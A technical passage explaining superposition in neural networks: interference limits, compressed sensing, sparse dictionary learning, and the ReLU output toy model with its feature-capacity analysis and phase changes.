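The earlier example shows why typical inputs are much easier. With 100 random active features in 4,000 dimensions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the interference grows only like √k and is about 0.16. An adversary could instead activate the 100 features, out of 100,000, that overlap most with the one being read, a set that a random draw would almost never produce. Those overlaps all have the same sign and average about 0.053, so they add up to about 5.3.

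Real inputs fall between the worst case, where the active features are chosen to break the decoder, and the case where they are independent. "Christmas" and "December", for example, tend to occur together, and Vompa notes that such features can also have similar directions. The interference is then systematic, and the √(k/m) estimate no longer applies.

### One ReLU step

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a nonlinear decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), for features that are either 0 or 1. They count it as successful if its output is positive for exactly the active features, a criterion called support recovery.

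In their random model, each feature is active independently with probability p. If the directions are close to a tight frame and have small overlaps, support recovery succeeds with high probability for up to order m/log n active features. Their bias subtracts the average interference and a further 1/2, which puts the cut-off halfway between inactive and active. The constants make the guaranteed limit lower than m/log n suggests. For m = 4,000 and n = 100,000, the theorem guarantees a 99% success rate for an average of only about 19 active features, and only if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound permits.

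If the decoder has to succeed on every input, the limit on active features falls to order √m for equiangular tight frames. For random Gaussian directions, the guaranteed number is smaller by a further factor of about √(log n). For example, one equiangular tight frame has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every overlap is +1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an inactive one reads at most 3/7 and an active one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold can separate them. With four, an inactive feature can read 4/7 and an active one can also read 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so the guaranteed limit is three. The same frame still correctly handles at least one input with six active features, because the overlaps on that input do not add up to the worst case.

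These limits resemble those for a linear decoder, and Garg and colleagues explain why. If ReLU(reading + b) is positive exactly when a feature is active, then the linear reading exceeds −b in exactly those cases. So adding the ReLU can't separate any inputs that a threshold on the linear reading can't. But it can greatly reduce the mean squared error by setting small errors on inactive features to zero.

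### Decoding the features jointly

The decoders so far read each feature without regard to the others. Compressed sensing, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed in the mid-2000s, looks for a whole set of feature values that explains the activation vector. Many vectors x satisfy Wx = h when n exceeds m. The decoder picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. With suitable random directions, it recovers every vector with at most k nonzero entries exactly, at a width of order

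k log(n/k)

For k = 100 and n = 100,000, k ln(n/k) is about 690. Even a width several times that is far smaller than the number of features.

This is possible because two different inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries. If W never maps such a difference to zero, no two k-sparse inputs produce the same activation vector. The usual guarantee relies on a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires W to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. The formula is also close to the number of bits needed to specify which features are active. For 100 active features out of 100,000, that number is about 1,140, and k log₂(n/k) is about 1,000.

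A simpler algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, shows where the advantage over a linear map comes from. It finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts the part of the activation vector that this feature explains, and reads the remainder again, now without that feature's interference. One layer can't do this, but several might. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a related algorithm, though this isn't evidence that training leads them to do so. If trained language models do something similar, they could use features that a standard sparse autoencoder misses, because its encoder is only a linear map followed by a threshold.

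With no restriction on the decoder, a single dimension can represent any number of on/off features. If feature i has the "direction" 2⁻ⁱ, the activation is a binary number whose digits are the features, which need not be sparse. But an error of one part in a million makes the digits beyond about the twentieth unreadable. Shi and colleagues therefore point out that the number of dimensions sets no limit until one also specifies the precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must be at least δ apart to be distinguishable, a layer with m dimensions carries at most m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

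### When features do not get rarer

The exponential counts assume that k stays the same as n grows. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, then about pn features are active at once, and the noise in a linear reading is about √(pn/m). Keeping it below a level σ requires

n ≤ σ²m/p

so the number of features grows only in proportion to the width. For p = 0.001 and m = 4,000, a layer with 100,000 features has the noise of 0.16 calculated above. With a million features, the noise is 0.5. The 2 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions in that space are no help, because if each belonged to a feature, 2 × 10¹⁴ of them would be active at once.

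A better decoder lets more features fit, but their number still doesn't grow exponentially with width if each feature is active with a fixed probability p. With n features, about k = pn are active at once. Substituting this into the compressed-sensing formula gives a width of order pn log(1/p), or about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension. For p = 0.001 this is about 145 at any width, ignoring constant factors. For the number of features to grow exponentially, each feature must become rarer as the total grows, with p falling roughly like 1/n. Language may partly meet this condition, since a longer list of concepts mostly adds rarer ones.

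All these figures are for storage with well-chosen directions. Training may produce a worse arrangement, and computing new features from the stored ones can require more width than storing them.

### Finding directions nobody has listed

In a trained network, the directions are unknown, but sparse coding can be used to estimate both the directions and the feature values from data. Its best-known early success is *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996), by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. They looked for a set of patterns, now usually called a dictionary, that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few patterns per patch. The patterns they found were small oriented edges, much like those that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to.

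Without sparsity, W and x could not be recovered from h = Wx, because mixing the columns of W and applying the inverse mixing to x leaves h unchanged. Most such mixtures turn a sparse x into one with many nonzero entries, so requiring sparsity rules them out. The order of the features and the scale of each one remain ambiguous, but this is harmless.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which nothing else is ambiguous. No two k-sparse vectors may produce the same h, and the data must cover enough combinations of features. With randomly drawn k-sparse vectors,

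N = ((k + 1)/β) · C(n, k)

samples suffice with probability at least 1 − β, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For n = 1,000, k = 5 and β = 0.05, this is about 10¹⁵ samples. The number is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows that uniqueness in principle can be far from a practical guarantee.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) extend uniqueness to dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that W never shrinks a 2k-sparse vector by more than a fixed factor, and that every combination of k features occurs with sufficiently varied values. Then any smaller dictionary that meets the same condition on shrinking and describes the data exactly must use at least twice as many features on some input. For example, a dictionary might save an entry by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalk-tree", but it would then need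 a second entry to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own.

The condition on combinations fails when one feature implies another. Suppose "poodle" (value x₂) is active only when "dog" (value x₁) is. Then for any positive λ,

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = (x₁ + λx₂)w₁ + x₂(w₂ − λw₁)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either direction for "poodle". The data can still show when each feature is active.

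Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for all the features can recover the most common ones, if it uses the right k and no two features always occur together. They tested a consequence of this with sparse autoencoders on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. A fixed set of features in the models would explain this stability, but so could biases that the autoencoders share.

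Finding the right directions is still not enough to recover the feature values. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse autoencoders that have no biases and are trained to rebuild h without a sparsity penalty. If the true directions form antipodal pairs or regular polygons, those directions are an optimal solution. In one example, feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. True values of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) give the activation vector (0.5, 0.2), which the autoencoder reads as (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest feature, feature 2, now looks weaker than feature 1. This reading rebuilds the activation vector perfectly with fewer features than the true values use, so no method that looks for the sparsest explanation would choose the true values. Cui and colleagues show that such errors vanish as features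 become extremely sparse.

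## The ReLU output model: interference and how a nonlinearity removes it

The capacity formulas assume well-chosen directions, but a network learns its directions during training. Elhage and colleagues built the ReLU output model to see whether ordinary training produces overlapping directions. The network compresses n feature values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct the original values.

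### The model and its assumptions

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Every feature is zero with probability S = 1 − p, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network then computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The bias b has one entry per feature. Since the columns of W are the feature directions, output i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

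Inside the ReLU, the first term is the feature's own signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The input stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with a neuron for every feature. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because most real features seem to be. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King. They made n larger than m because language models store information about little-known people, probably more of them than the models have neurons. Importance varies because some features are more useful for a task than others, as floppy ears are for sorting dogs by breed. The uniform distribution of values between 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and they thought an exponential or power-law distribution would be just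 as natural.

The decoder reuses W instead of learning a second matrix, so each feature has one unambiguous direction. Wᵀ would recover every value exactly if the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, and it does so approximately when they are nearly perpendicular. The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that this argument also explains why the hidden layer has no ReLU. With one there, Wᵀ would no longer be the obvious decoder, and the matrix of inner products WᵀW would no longer describe the whole path from input to output. The output has a ReLU because real networks usually apply a nonlinearity when they use a feature.

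These choices make the model simpler than a real network in several ways. The model only stores and reconstructs features, whereas a real layer also computes new ones. Its hidden layer has no preferred axes, so it can't show when a neuron will be monosemantic. Its features occur independently, whereas real features such as "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together. And because h = Wx by construction, every feature is represented as a direction, so experiments on the model can't test whether real networks represent features this way.

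### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They share one dimension as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], so the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. With zero bias, the ReLU decoder outputs ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. The best linear decoder outputs p + h/2 and p − h/2.

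| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability | h | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | (p, p) |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | (p + ½, p − ½) |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | (p − ½, p + ½) |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | (p, p) |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only in the last row, where the features cancel and it outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total squared error, or risk, is 2p². Storing feature 1 alone and always outputting 0 for feature 2 has a risk of p, which is higher whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that this baseline is a little unfair, since a network can output the dropped feature's average instead of 0. Doing so lowers the baseline's risk to p(1 − p) and the break-even point to p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, the antipodal pair has a risk of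 0.0002, compared with 0.0099 for dropping a feature.

The ReLU decoder's score for each feature is R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A linear decoder can't get above R² = 1/2 at any p. It makes an error of about a half on both features whenever either one is active, and those inputs become rare only as fast as the features do. So a low score from a linear probe, a linear map that researchers train to read a property from activations, doesn't prove the property is missing.

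### Why a linear model gains nothing from overlap

The linear decoder's total error in this example is p(1 − p), exactly what it would be if the network stored one feature and guessed the average of the other. This is an instance of a general rule. Adapting an analysis of linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the model without its ReLU as proportional to

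Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as each direction's length approaches 1. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls this reduction in loss the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference, which is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular.

Because WᵀW has rank at most m, it follows from a standard theorem about low-rank approximation that the two sums together are at least the total of the n − m smallest importances. The network reaches that minimum by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest. This is the same as keeping the principal components, the directions along which the importance-weighted data vary most. Sparsity doesn't change the solution, because it changes the variance of all the features by the same factor.

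Without the ReLU, if all features are equally important, overlapping directions can match the loss of dedicated ones but can't lower it. For example, five features can be arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, each with a squared length of 2/5. The loss from recovering each feature at less than full strength is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The loss from interference is 0.4² × 7.5 = 1.2, where 7.5 is the sum of the squared cosines between each feature and the other four. The total loss is 3, the same as storing two features perfectly and dropping three.

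### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

With the ReLU in place there is no such simple formula, but Elhage and colleagues got most of the way by grouping inputs according to how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ is the sum of the losses over all combinations of exactly k active features. For small p, each further active feature multiplies the weight by roughly p, so the first two terms dominate. With n = 20 and p = 0.01, about 82% of inputs are empty, 16.5% have one active feature and 1.7% have two or more.

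The empty inputs contribute only a penalty on positive biases, since the correct output is zero everywhere. That leaves the inputs with one active feature:

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ Iᵢ(xᵢ − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ))² dxᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ Iⱼ ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)xᵢ + bⱼ)² dxᵢ

where the integrals run from 0 to 1. The two sums correspond to feature benefit and interference in the linear model. The difference is that the overlap now sits inside a ReLU, so the interference can be zero even when the directions are not perpendicular.

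This is enough to show that a network with rare, independent, equally important features should always use some superposition. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, start from a network that gives each of m features its own dimension, then add one more feature pointing opposite to one of the others. This reduces the error by an amount of order p, because the new feature is no longer lost whenever it is active. Interference between the two features adds error only of order p², because it occurs only when both are active.

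The expansion is less useful in large networks, where many features are active at once even if each is rare. Guo and colleagues also trained the model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Inputs with at most one active feature almost never occur in such data, yet the trained networks still represented more features than they had dimensions at every width shown. The one-active term explains why superposition appears in small models, but superposition does not depend on that term dominating.

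### What the ReLU and the bias each do

The ReLU removes negative interference without changing the active feature's reading. For example, three features can be stored like red, green and blue in the colour example, along arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. If the bias is zero and only feature 1 is active, with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns them into t, 0 and 0, so recovery is exact for any positive t. Without the ReLU, the two negative readings would add t²/2 to the squared error.

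When two of the three features are active with value 1, their readings drop to 1/2 each. The decoder causes this drop, since the hidden vector still identifies both values, as it did for the colours. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two. If each feature is independently active with probability 0.05, exactly one is active on 13.5% of inputs, exactly two on 0.7%, and all three on about one input in 8,000.

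In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive overlap with one another, and antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes reach this limit. A network that stores more than two features per dimension must therefore have some positive interference, which a ReLU with zero bias does not remove.

A negative bias shifts small positive readings below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. In the pentagon, an active feature at full strength gives each of its two neighbours a reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes both errors, but it also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69 and erases any value below 0.31.

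The network can partly correct the shrinkage by lengthening its feature directions. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies the outputs by α. With α = 1.45, a feature with value 1 is again output as 1, but a feature with value 0.5 is still output as only 0.28. No single α can correct both, because the bias subtracts the same amount from strong and weak values.

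The best setting therefore lets some interference through. On inputs with one active feature, the pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five outputs, is 0.064 with arrows of length 1 and no bias. A bias strong enough to remove all the interference, with longer arrows to compensate, lowers the error to 0.032. A milder bias of −0.2 with a squared arrow length of 1.2 lowers it to 0.018, because it removes interference from weakly active features while keeping most of the signal. Two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped would average 0.067, so almost all of the pentagon's advantage comes from the bias.

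Trained networks make the same adjustments. Elhage and colleagues found that the arrows in learned pentagons aren't exactly length 1, which they explained by saying that the model uses a slightly negative bias and changes the lengths to compensate. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that, in several studies, larger toy models also learned small negative biases that were nearly the same for every feature.

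When many features are active, the interference on each reading is roughly a random number η, positive or negative. In the approximation of Guo and colleagues, where all directions have length s and all biases equal b, an active feature of value v produces ReLU(s²v + s²η + b) and an inactive one produces ReLU(s²η + b). Lowering b makes the inactive outputs more accurate and the active ones less accurate. When features are sparse, inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so a negative bias reduces the total error.

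How much the network needs a ReLU depends on the loss. Squared error over all n outputs penalises any nonzero output for an inactive feature. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model whose loss counts only the active features, which lets dozens of features fit into two dimensions with no nonlinearity. This works because a feature represented by an arrow of length 1 is read correctly when no other feature is active, and errors on the other outputs don't count towards the loss. Whether this is a fair test depends on the task. A later layer that uses only the strongest feature could work with such a code, but one that adds up many outputs would also add up the errors on inactive features.

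### What training finds

The network that learned the pentagon at p = 0.1 stored fewer of its five features, which had decreasing importance, when the data were denser. At p = 1, where every feature was always active, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, it stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs.

The main experiment of Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, with importances Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so that the first feature counted nearly 900 times as much as the last. They trained a linear version and several ReLU versions with different values of p. The trained networks are small enough to print in full as a picture of WᵀW and b. Diagonal entries near 1 mark the features that a network has stored, and nonzero entries off the diagonal mark interference. For each feature, they also plotted the length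 of its direction and the total squared overlap

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. This is zero if the feature has its dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, the other features can together produce as strong a reading along that direction as the feature itself.

The linear network stored the five most important features at every sparsity level. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, where WᵀW was an identity matrix for the top five features and zero everywhere else. The biases were zero for the stored features and p/2 for the dropped ones, since the average value is the best constant guess.

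As p fell, the ReLU network began storing additional features in antipodal pairs. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important ones kept their own. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition, and the network fit in more of them using arrangements other than pairs. Positive interference and negative biases appeared at this stage, as expected once the network had used up the overlaps whose interference the ReLU removes without a bias.

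Arithmetic with on/off features accounts for the order. Suppose the network pairs feature 6, the first one that doesn't fit, with feature 5. It saves I₆p(1 − p) by no longer dropping feature 6 and loses (I₅ + I₆)p² when the two coincide. With these importances, the pairing pays for any p below 0.29. Pairing feature 6 with feature 1 would put a much more important feature at risk and would only pay below 0.13. (The exact boundaries are different for features with graded values.)

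A larger version with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ gave essentially the same results. Readers can repeat the 20-feature experiment on an interactive web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, with p set anywhere from 0.001 to 1.

Several outside researchers replicated the basic results, and their comments appear alongside the original paper. They include Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn of the University of Tübingen. Wu and Mossing called the results surprisingly easy to reproduce. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) rebuilt the model and also found that interference grows with sparsity and that the ReLU is essential for suppressing it. So many independent implementations make a programming error a very unlikely explanation.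 The replications don't show whether larger networks with real data behave the same way, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over.

Some replications also showed that details of the model matter. Sachan's group found that the conditions under which features share a dimension look quite different with other activation functions. McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases, and found a solution that the original paper had missed. If both features are important and often active, the best network can store them along nearly the same direction, with both weights about 0.71, and output roughly their average for each. The lack of biases helps explain this. When both features are always active, outputting their average gives a total squared error of 1/12, while dropping one and outputting 0 for it gives an error of 1/3. With a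 bias, the network could output 0.5 for the dropped feature instead, which reduces the error to 1/12.

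## When a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped

In the networks described above, each feature ended up in a dimension of its own, in a shared one, or dropped. Elhage and colleagues measured where a feature stands between these outcomes with a quantity they called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes j = i. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, used the name capacity and a different formula:

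Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first formula by ‖wᵢ‖² gives the second, so the two are the same quantity.

### Fractions of a dimension

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2 if the two vectors are equally long, and each feature in the pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. The formula is undefined for a dropped feature, whose vector has length zero, so Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

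The capacities of all the features add up to at most m. To see why, let G = WᵀW, let gᵢ be its i-th column, and let eᵢ be the unit vector along the i-th axis of the n-dimensional feature space. Then Cᵢ = Gᵢᵢ²/‖gᵢ‖², which is the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and eᵢ. Every column of G lies in the same subspace of at most m dimensions, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection of eᵢ onto that subspace. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace.

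The pentagon reaches the limit, since 5 × 2/5 = 2. Two features at 60 degrees in a plane do not, because each has a capacity of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a network reaches the limit only if its features split into groups at right angles to one another, with each group forming a tight frame in its own subspace (up to a change of scale).

For independent features with equal variance, capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its linear reading, which is why a linear decoder scored R² = 0.4 on the pentagon. Capacity does not measure how accurately the ReLU output model reconstructs a feature. For example, a feature whose arrow has length 0.01 and is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, but the model would output it at a ten-thousandth of its true value.

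### Two features competing for one dimension

Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension to find out what determines a feature's capacity. Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I. Each is active with probability p, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compared three solutions: W = [1, 0], which drops feature 2; W = [0, 1], which drops feature 1; and the antipodal pair W = [1, −1], which keeps both.

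Their losses are easy to work out if there is no bias. The square of an active feature's value averages 1/3, so dropping feature 2 costs Ip/3 and dropping feature 1 costs p/3. The pair makes errors only when both features are active. If x₁ is the larger value, the network outputs x₁ − x₂ and 0, so both outputs are too low by x₂. In general, both are off by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The pair therefore costs (1 + I)p²/6, and it beats both alternatives when

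p < 2 · min(1, I) / (1 + I)

At I = 0.1, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.18. Feature 2 matters so little that sharing is worthwhile only if it rarely disturbs feature 1. The limit is the same at I = 10, where feature 1 is the less important one. At I = 1, sharing is better at any p below 1. For the on/off features of the previous section, the limit in the same comparison was 1/2, because a collision between two of them erases both completely.

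As with on/off features, a bias makes dropping a feature cheaper. The loss from dropping feature 2 falls to I(p/3 − p²/4), a special case of a formula that Guo and colleagues give for unrepresented features. If I is at most 1 and the pair keeps its biases at zero, sharing now wins below

p = 4I / (2 + 5I)

This limit is 0.16 at I = 0.1 and 4/7 (about 0.57) at I = 1. A small positive bias can offset some of the pair's loss from collisions, so the true limits are slightly higher. The bias hardly matters for rare features, because it reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p², while dropping the feature adds a loss proportional to p.

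### Why the change is called first-order

As p rises past the limit, dropping a feature replaces the pair as the best candidate. At I = 0.1, feature 2's weight jumps from −1 to 0 and its capacity from 1/2 to 0. The loss doesn't jump, because the two loss curves cross at that point, but its slope drops abruptly from 0.067 to 0.033. Physicists call a transition first-order if a first derivative of the energy is discontinuous in this way, as when water boils. Elhage and colleagues borrowed the term, though they used "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous change. In physics, sharp transitions normally require a system of unlimited size.

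But comparing a fixed list of candidates always produces jumps, so this calculation can't show that a network free to choose any weights would jump too. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained ten networks at each point on a grid of settings, with I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they discarded the network with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram had the three expected regions, and the boundaries between them looked sharp.

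They also trained networks with three features in two dimensions, where features 1 and 2 have importance 1 and feature 3 has importance I. There are now four candidates. Without biases, their losses are:

| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop feature 3 | Ip/3 |
| Drop feature 1 or 2 | p/3 |
| Pair feature 3 with feature 1 or 2 | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Pair features 1 and 2 | p²/3 |

If I is below 1, feature 3 shares a dimension when p is below 2I/(1 + I), and the network drops it otherwise. If I is above 1, feature 3 gets its own dimension at every p, because the other two can share. This is the main difference from the one-dimensional case, where an important feature can only have its own dimension if the network drops the other one. The trained networks again fell into distinct regions. Elhage and colleagues left out of the calculation the triangle of three arrows 120 degrees apart. This probably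 matters little, because when features are rare and equally important and the network has no biases, the triangle has a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for a pair plus a dedicated dimension.

A network with five features in two dimensions gives more direct evidence that trained networks can cross from one loss curve to another. When p = 0.05 for all five features, the network arranges them as a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the pentagon first deformed and then collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they could follow the loss of each one on both sides of the change and see the curves cross.

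Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, reproduced the sharp boundaries for two features in one dimension and three features in two, and also found them for three features in one. The boundaries were gradual in mixture-of-experts models, in which a learned router sends each input to one of several small networks. The router changes how often each feature reaches each expert, so the sparsity and importance within an expert are no longer those the experimenter set. The mixtures also had more dimensions in total, because each expert was as wide as the ordinary network, and this alone would make dropping a feature less necessary. Network size also matters, as Guo and colleagues found a continuous transition in networks with thousands of features.

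### The exact solution for two features

McGrath's exact calculation for this model without biases, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, does not require a list of candidates. He treated the inputs where a feature is zero as separate point masses, and replaced each ReLU by restricting the integral to the region where that ReLU's input is positive.

He called the solution with both weights near 1/√2, or 0.71, the "confused feature" regime. It exists because feature values are never negative, so with two positive weights the ReLU changes nothing and the network is linear. The best single direction for two equally important, non-negative features is then the direction of their sum. At I = 1, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which equals the loss a network with a bias incurs by dropping one of the features. At this equal importance, the confused solution has a lower loss than the antipodal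 pair when p is above 4/7.

McGrath also found that only some of the transitions are abrupt. The change between the antipodal pair and the confused solution appeared to be discontinuous. In another case, the best weights moved smoothly from one familiar arrangement to another as the sparsity changed, which he thought explained a blurry patch in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet. Comparing only the simple candidates misses such gradual changes. For instance, [1, 0] is never quite optimal without a bias. A slightly positive second weight makes the network output a little of feature 2 whenever feature 1 is active, which helps on inputs where both are active. The best value of this weight grows with p and I, so a dropped feature can gradually turn into a confused one.

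For some settings, the loss has two minima. Near a boundary, a much smaller range of starting weights may lead to the better minimum than to the worse one. A diagram of trained networks can therefore show the boundary in a slightly different place from a diagram of the best possible networks.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues ask how a layer's m units of capacity are divided among features when no feature can take more than one unit. They prove that, under their definition of capacity, every such division is geometrically possible. If extra capacity also never increases the loss, then at the optimum all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. Otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below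 this common level even at zero capacity, and a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that level at one unit.

Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the marginal benefit falls, it is best to spread capacity across features. If it rises, an extra unit helps more when it goes to a feature that already has some, so it is best to give some features full capacity and the others none.

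To calculate these returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a model that computes something instead of storing its input. The target is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ sets how much feature i matters. The network has m neurons, fewer than the n features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error works out to

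L = (K − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where K is the average of xᵢ⁴. For features with this mean and variance, K is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. The first sum is the error in each feature's own contribution. The second is interference: the output depends on products such as x₁x₂, which have no effect on the target.

The loss can be rewritten in terms of capacity, because the squared overlaps of feature i with the others add up to ‖wᵢ‖⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1). With the best choice of arrow lengths, the marginal benefit of capacity to feature i is

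2 · [(K − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (K − 3)Cᵢ)]²

If K is above 3, this falls as Cᵢ grows, so returns diminish and features of similar importance share dimensions. If K is below 3, this rises as Cᵢ grows, and no sharing occurs. At exactly 3, both sums in the loss have weight 2, so the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the vᵢ. Minimizing it is the same low-rank approximation problem as in the linear model, where overlap could do as well as dedicated dimensions but no better.

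A normal distribution has a kurtosis, K, of 3. A feature that is active with probability p, with active values spread evenly over an interval centered on zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Suppose two such features, with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5, compete for a single neuron. At p = 0.1, K is 18 and the features get capacities of 0.71 and 0.29. The network would drop feature 2 only if v₂ were below about 0.12. At p = 0.9, K is 2 and feature 1 gets the whole neuron, as it would even if v₂ were 0.99.

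The threshold is on kurtosis, and sparsity matters only because it raises kurtosis. A feature that is never zero but has heavy tails, such as one with a Laplace distribution (K = 6), would also meet the threshold. Shi and colleagues caution that the result holds for this quadratic model with independent, centred features, and that it describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

### How the activation function changes the diagram

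In the quadratic model, a feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance grows, provided K is above 3. In the ReLU output model, Scherlis and colleagues measured capacities close to 1/2 across a large region.

In the quadratic model, squaring treats positive and negative overlaps alike, so opposite directions have no special advantage. The squared length of a shared feature's vector is proportional to its capacity, so a less important feature can take a smaller share. A ReLU removes negative interference, so representing two features in opposite directions causes almost no error when features are rare. Both vectors also need a length of about 1, because most active inputs contain only one of the two features and the network has to output it at full strength. Two opposite vectors of equal length have a capacity of 1/2 each, whatever the importance of their features.

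The difference is largest for very important features. Scherlis and colleagues trained both models with six features in three dimensions and varied the importance of one. In the quadratic model, that feature always gets its own dimension if its v is at least 2.5 times that of the others, however sparse the features are. In the ReLU model, it still shared a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important. Judging from the loss formulas for pairs, this is probably because three antipodal pairs hold all six features, while giving one feature its own dimension leaves only two for the other five. The network then has to drop one of the five, which adds p/3 to the loss. Without biases, this lowers the total loss only if the important feature's weight in the loss is above 2/p − 1, or 199 at p = 0.01. (Packing the five into a pentagon with a bias lowers this threshold, but it still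 grows as features get rarer.) With six features in five dimensions, the network needs only one pair and can form it from two less important features, and Scherlis and colleagues saw no such persistent sharing in that case.

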